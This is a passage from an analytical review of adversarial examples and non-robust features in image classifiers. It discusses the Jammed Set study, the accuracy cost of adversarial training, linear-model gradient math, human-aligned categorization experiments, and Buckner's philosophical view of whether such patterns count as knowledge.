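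### Photographs that only the robust network gets right

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, argue that non-robust patterns also cause errors on photographs that nobody has altered. They ran two ResNet-50s on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 1, and sorted the images by which network was right:

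| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

They call the 2,140 images that only the robust network classified correctly the Jammed Set. They think misleading fine patterns in these images outweigh the visible evidence. To test this, they filtered out the images' high frequencies, which carry fine detail. The standard network then classified 31.8% of the Jammed Set correctly. On the images both networks had got right, the same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. A stronger filter lowered its accuracy to 23.7% on the 5,002 images only the standard network had got right.

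These figures are less striking than they look, because of how the sets were chosen. The standard network's accuracy is 0% on the Jammed Set by definition and 100% on the 5,002 images, so any change to the images that alters the outcome of close decisions can only raise the first figure and lower the second. Many of the decisions seem to have been close. Cropping 2% off the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the Jammed Set and 873 others into it. The standard network's average confidence in its wrong answers on the Jammed Set was 52%, compared with 66% for its right answers on the images that only it classified correctly.

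When the images are cropped, the Jammed Set stays at around 4% to 5% of them, but its members change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the fit between model and data rather than in particular bad photographs. But close decisions would produce the same change in membership whatever made them close. It would help to compare two standard networks trained from different random starts, because they would also disagree about some photographs, and only disagreement beyond that level would have anything to do with robustness. It would also help to know how many images the filter corrects among the 9,787 that both networks got wrong.

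The medical study is therefore better evidence that networks rely on non-robust features. The photographs suggest that this reliance sometimes causes errors. If fine patterns explain the disagreements, they help the standard network more than twice as often as they hurt it.

### The present price of robustness

This robust ResNet-50 has a net accuracy loss of about 5.7 points, the difference between the 10.0% and the 4.3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the same loss for 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model for each task. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

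| Task and budget | Unmodified images | Under AutoAttack | Best standard model | Average loss against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

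The best standard models often differ in design from the robust ones, so comparing the two exaggerates how much performance robust models lose. The last column instead compares each robust model with a standard model of the same architecture and averages the results. Robust models without an exact match were left out, which excluded many models for three of the four tasks. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so better models may exist.

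A more controlled comparison trains the same network with and without adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this with three sizes of transformer on ImageNet and found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10%. Training with very weak attacks can be an exception. *RobustART* (2021) found that partly adversarial training with perturbations of at most 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers, though it lowered that of convolutional networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reported a method that raises both clean and robust accuracy, but only compared with earlier kinds of adversarial training, so it reduces the loss in clean accuracy without removing it.

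Part of this loss of accuracy may reflect the extra data and compute that robust training needs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained a large network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images, and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Standard training needs far fewer samples to produce an accurate network on CIFAR-10.

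### Failures without an attacker

If networks rely on fragile patterns, ordinary changes to images should also break them. This was the main point of one comment that Engstrom and colleagues answered in the 2019 Distill discussion. The comment described adversarial examples as the worst case of a familiar problem, in which models learn superficial correlations and fail when these change.

The comment's main evidence was an experiment in which researchers removed all but the highest frequencies from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested networks on the results. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks assigned 50% of them to the correct class out of 1,000.

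The relabelled datasets were made with a trained model, but these images were made with only a fixed filter, so the useful patterns must have been in the original photographs. However, the experiment only shows what a network can use when nothing else is available. It doesn't show whether a network trained on unfiltered photographs relies on the same patterns.

The patterns also aren't entirely alien to people, who can see them after raising the contrast of the filtered images. "Invisible" here means only that the patterns are too faint to see, not that people couldn't make sense of them.

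The comment also pointed out that adversarial training makes some ordinary failures worse. It helps with noise in the middle and high frequencies, but it lowered accuracy on images with simulated fog, a low-frequency change, from 85.7% to 55.3%. So a robust network may just depend on different superficial patterns. Mouton and colleagues' results average over many kinds of corruption, so they may hide some that the robust networks handle badly.

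Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small changes under a norm are only a tiny part of what a model should withstand, and welcomed the high-frequency experiment as support for their view. But they disagreed about how obvious the connection was, writing that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear in better models, rather than as a sign of useful features.

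### The gradient in training and the gradient in an attack

Both training and attacks follow gradients of the same loss, and a linear model shows how the two are related. Let the score be $w \cdot x$ and the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, and its gradients are

$$\nabla_w L = -c\,y\,x, \qquad \nabla_x L = -c\,y\,w, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y\,w\cdot x}}.$$

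$c$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. Apart from $c$ and the sign, the weight gradient is the image and the input gradient is the weight vector. Each training step therefore adds a multiple of an image to the weights, while an attack changes an image by adding a multiple of the weight vector.

The margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive when the answer is correct. As in the three-pixel example from the background section, an L-infinity attack lowers it by

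$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

This sum makes no distinction between weights that help on new data and weights that came from accidents of the training sample. To see how much each kind contributes, take the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues' toy distribution: 10,000 inputs, each with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1. Starting from zero weights, $c$ is one half for every example, so the first training step makes $w$ proportional to the average of $y\,x$ over the training set. With $n$ training examples, this average is

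$$w_j = 0.03 + v_j,$$

where 0.03 is the true signal and $v_j$ is leftover noise with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. On a new example the signal part contributes 9 to the margin on average ($10{,}000 \times 0.03^2$), and the noise part contributes about nothing. On the training examples, however, the noise part adds $10{,}000/n$, because each example's own noise went into the weights.

| Training examples | Average margin on training examples | Accuracy on new examples | Margin lost per unit of $\varepsilon$, through signal | Margin lost per unit of $\varepsilon$, through noise | Budget that cancels a margin of 9 |
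|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109 | 80.6% | 71 | 763 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 98.1% | 197 | 161 | 0.025 |
| Unlimited | 9 | 99.9% | 300 | 0 | 0.030 |

With 100 examples, the attack works almost entirely through fitted noise. With 1,000, it uses signal and noise in similar amounts. With unlimited data, there is no fitted noise, and all of the attack's effect comes from weights that make the model accurate, yet the budget it needs has risen only from 0.025 to 0.030. In this model, removing the fitted noise would improve robustness only a little.

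An attack on a linear model therefore exposes what training put into the weights. But the attacker also searches for the worst change to a single example, whereas training only averages over examples as they come. In the model trained on 1,000 examples, shifting each input up or down by 0.025 at random typically changes the margin by about 0.1. If we instead use the weights to choose the signs, the margin falls by 9, around 80 times as much. Changes that line up with 10,000 weights at once practically never occur by chance, so the average loss barely penalizes sensitivity to them.

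Adversarial training adds the missing penalty. Since the worst change to a linear model has a simple formula, its loss becomes

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(y\,w\cdot x \,-\, \varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|)}\right).$$

Each unit of absolute weight now carries a penalty of $\varepsilon$, so a weight helps only if it raises the margin by more than its penalty. A weak feature with mean 0.03 doesn't help at any $\varepsilon$ above 0.03, however many such features there are.

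### Where deep networks differ

One input gradient gives all of a linear model's weights up to scale, but a deep network has a different gradient at each image. In a ReLU network, the gradient is the product of all the layers' weight matrices, with the rows for units inactive on that image set to zero. An attack on one photograph therefore shows what the network responds to near that photograph, which may be a small part of what it has learned. The attack can also show a response the network never used, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment with stacked blocks.

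A linear model also gives a pattern the same weight in every image, so adding a certain texture raises the "dog" score by the same amount on a ship as on a lawn. Zhang and colleagues tested something like this on a deep network by combining the high frequencies of a Jammed Set image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks classified correctly. The standard network gave the Jammed Set image's wrong answer for only 0.17% of random pairs. They conclude that the misleading patterns work only when they line up with the larger shapes of their own image.

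That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the result. The second image had clear evidence for its own class, while the first was often a close decision. A linear model could easily give the same answer for the second image even if the grafted pattern kept its full effect. Measuring the change in the wrong class's score, instead of counting changed answers, would show whether the pattern lost its effect or was outweighed by the other evidence in the image.

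Linear models and deep networks differ most on images unlike any in the training set. If the training data vary in every direction, fitting them determines a linear model's output on every input. A deep network can fit the same data and still behave in almost any way on other inputs, including images a tiny step away from a photograph. Dividing a deep network's sensitivity into signal and fitted noise is therefore incomplete, because some of it may come from the random starting weights or from the way features overlap inside the network. A new network trained on the perturbations from Nakkiran's ensemble attack learns nothing that helps it classify photographs, and the weaknesses this attack exploits could come from fitted noise, the starting weights or overlapping features.

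### Is the objective at fault, or the model?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective people set. Standard training rewards accuracy, and a network that uses faint predictive patterns meets that objective. Its answers under attack count as mistakes only because people consider the original and altered images the same, and nothing in the training data indicates that they are. On this view, the remedy is to add a human notion of similarity to the objective.

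Researchers usually limit the size of a perturbation to keep an attack from changing an image's true class, but this limit is a poor substitute for human judgement. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the models become. People given the attacked images would also reach only about 90%, because some of the images no longer show what their labels say. So even an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes that alter the class, and a classifier with a perfect score under it would be misclassifying some of the altered images.

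A network can also resist attacks within the perturbation budget and still draw its categories in the wrong places. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the strongest robust ImageNet networks, the best of which had 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. For each pair of networks, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently labeled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

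People mostly agreed with each other, as the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each network predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made so that it would disagree with another network. The average over the four networks has to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always disagree and every human choice matches exactly one of them. These scores therefore show only that none of the four was closer to people than the rest.

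The better test used 17 robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3%. The search selected pictures that at least one robust network gets wrong, so agreement on ordinary photographs would be higher. Still, the gap shows that resisting small changes to a picture isn't enough to make a network categorize pictures as people do.

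Nakkiran blames the model at least partly, since the bugs he describes are failures even by the standard of the original objective. In the linear example, his description fits the model trained on 100 examples, and Ilyas and colleagues' description fits the one trained on unlimited data. Real networks lie somewhere in between, and Crawford and colleagues' measurements suggest that which description fits a given attack depends heavily on the attack's budget.

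### Could the patterns be knowledge?

Both positions assume that a network would be better off without these patterns. The philosopher Buckner (2020) questions this in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, starting from a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet we expect only the first to hold in future. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of which things are alike, and that it mostly works. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting our sense of similarity only as far as it succeeds, and a network that measures similarity differently might succeed where we don't.

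Buckner offers protein folding as a possible case. Neural networks predict the shapes of proteins better than models built on principles that people understand, and they may do so by detecting patterns that span the whole molecule and that nobody can grasp. He presents the similarity between these patterns and non-robust image features as speculation.

He sees a third possibility between signal and noise, the artefact, so he doesn't conclude that every predictive pattern is knowledge. A lens flare in a photograph is useful for predicting where the sun was and how bright it was, but the lens made the flare, and anyone who took it for an object in the scene would be wrong. A network's internal processing might produce similar artefacts. However, a pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Some birds, for example, have a fourth kind of colour receptor and see markings on plumage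 that looks plain to us.

Buckner suggests three ways to tell whether a pattern is a real feature or an artefact. Researchers could work out which design choices produce which patterns, as they did with the checkerboard textures that early image generators left in their pictures. They could check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They could also intervene to test for effects that a real feature should have and an artefact should not.

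The second test has had mixed results so far. Non-robust features transfer between architectures, but much less well between supervised and self-supervised training. A pattern that only one kind of learner learns might be an artefact, or it might just be hard for the others to learn.

The intervention test is more promising for medical images than for photographs of cats. Suppose a network detects a disease from a faint texture in a scan. The texture is probably connected with the disease if treatment removes it from the next scan, and it probably came from the equipment if changing the scanner removes it. Whether a hospital should want its network to ignore the texture depends on where the texture comes from. Mouton and colleagues' corruption tests can't distinguish the two sources, because blurring an image destroys fine tissue structure as thoroughly as traces of the scanner.

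### What follows for understanding and trusting networks

One argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is that adversarial examples are definitively features. It relies mainly on the relabelled datasets and gives less weight to transfer and the loss of accuracy, both of which have other explanations. If networks depend on patterns that people can't recognise, then explanations based on familiar concepts such as fur and ears will always leave something out. According to this argument, training networks to be understandable in the first place, for example by adversarial training, would be better than relying on people's intuitions about finished ones.

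The word "definitively" overstates the evidence. Part of the case was that bugs appear only when an attacker looks for them, but Crawford and colleagues have since found many in ordinary attacks with small budgets. It is also doubtful that people can't understand something just because they can't see it. A person could follow an explanation based on a faint trace of dog-nose texture, for example, even though it would be unfamiliar.

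One can also argue the opposite, that attacks on inputs reveal little about what training finds. Training has to satisfy thousands or millions of examples with one set of weights, while an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values to change a single answer. A search with that much freedom will find a failure in almost any complicated function. Even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, are fragile. The images that the search finds almost never occur by chance, as the factor of 80 in the linear example suggests, so a network could have learned exactly what its designers wanted and still fail on them.

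This argument is right that a successful attack is weak evidence that a network's training went wrong. Error rates on foggy photographs or scans from new hospitals are better evidence of how the network will do in use. The argument is weaker about the content of the attack. If the search found only arbitrary failures, a new network trained on the results could not learn to classify real photographs, but one trained on $D_{\text{det}}$ does. The attacks therefore carry usable information about the target class, which must have come from what the attacked network learned.

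The argument also assumes that nobody selects the inputs. This assumption fails when a program searches for inputs that get a high score from a network, as image generators do when they raise a classifier's score for a class. The search leads to rare inputs that counted for little in the average training loss, and the network's behaviour on them matters as much as its accuracy on ordinary photographs.
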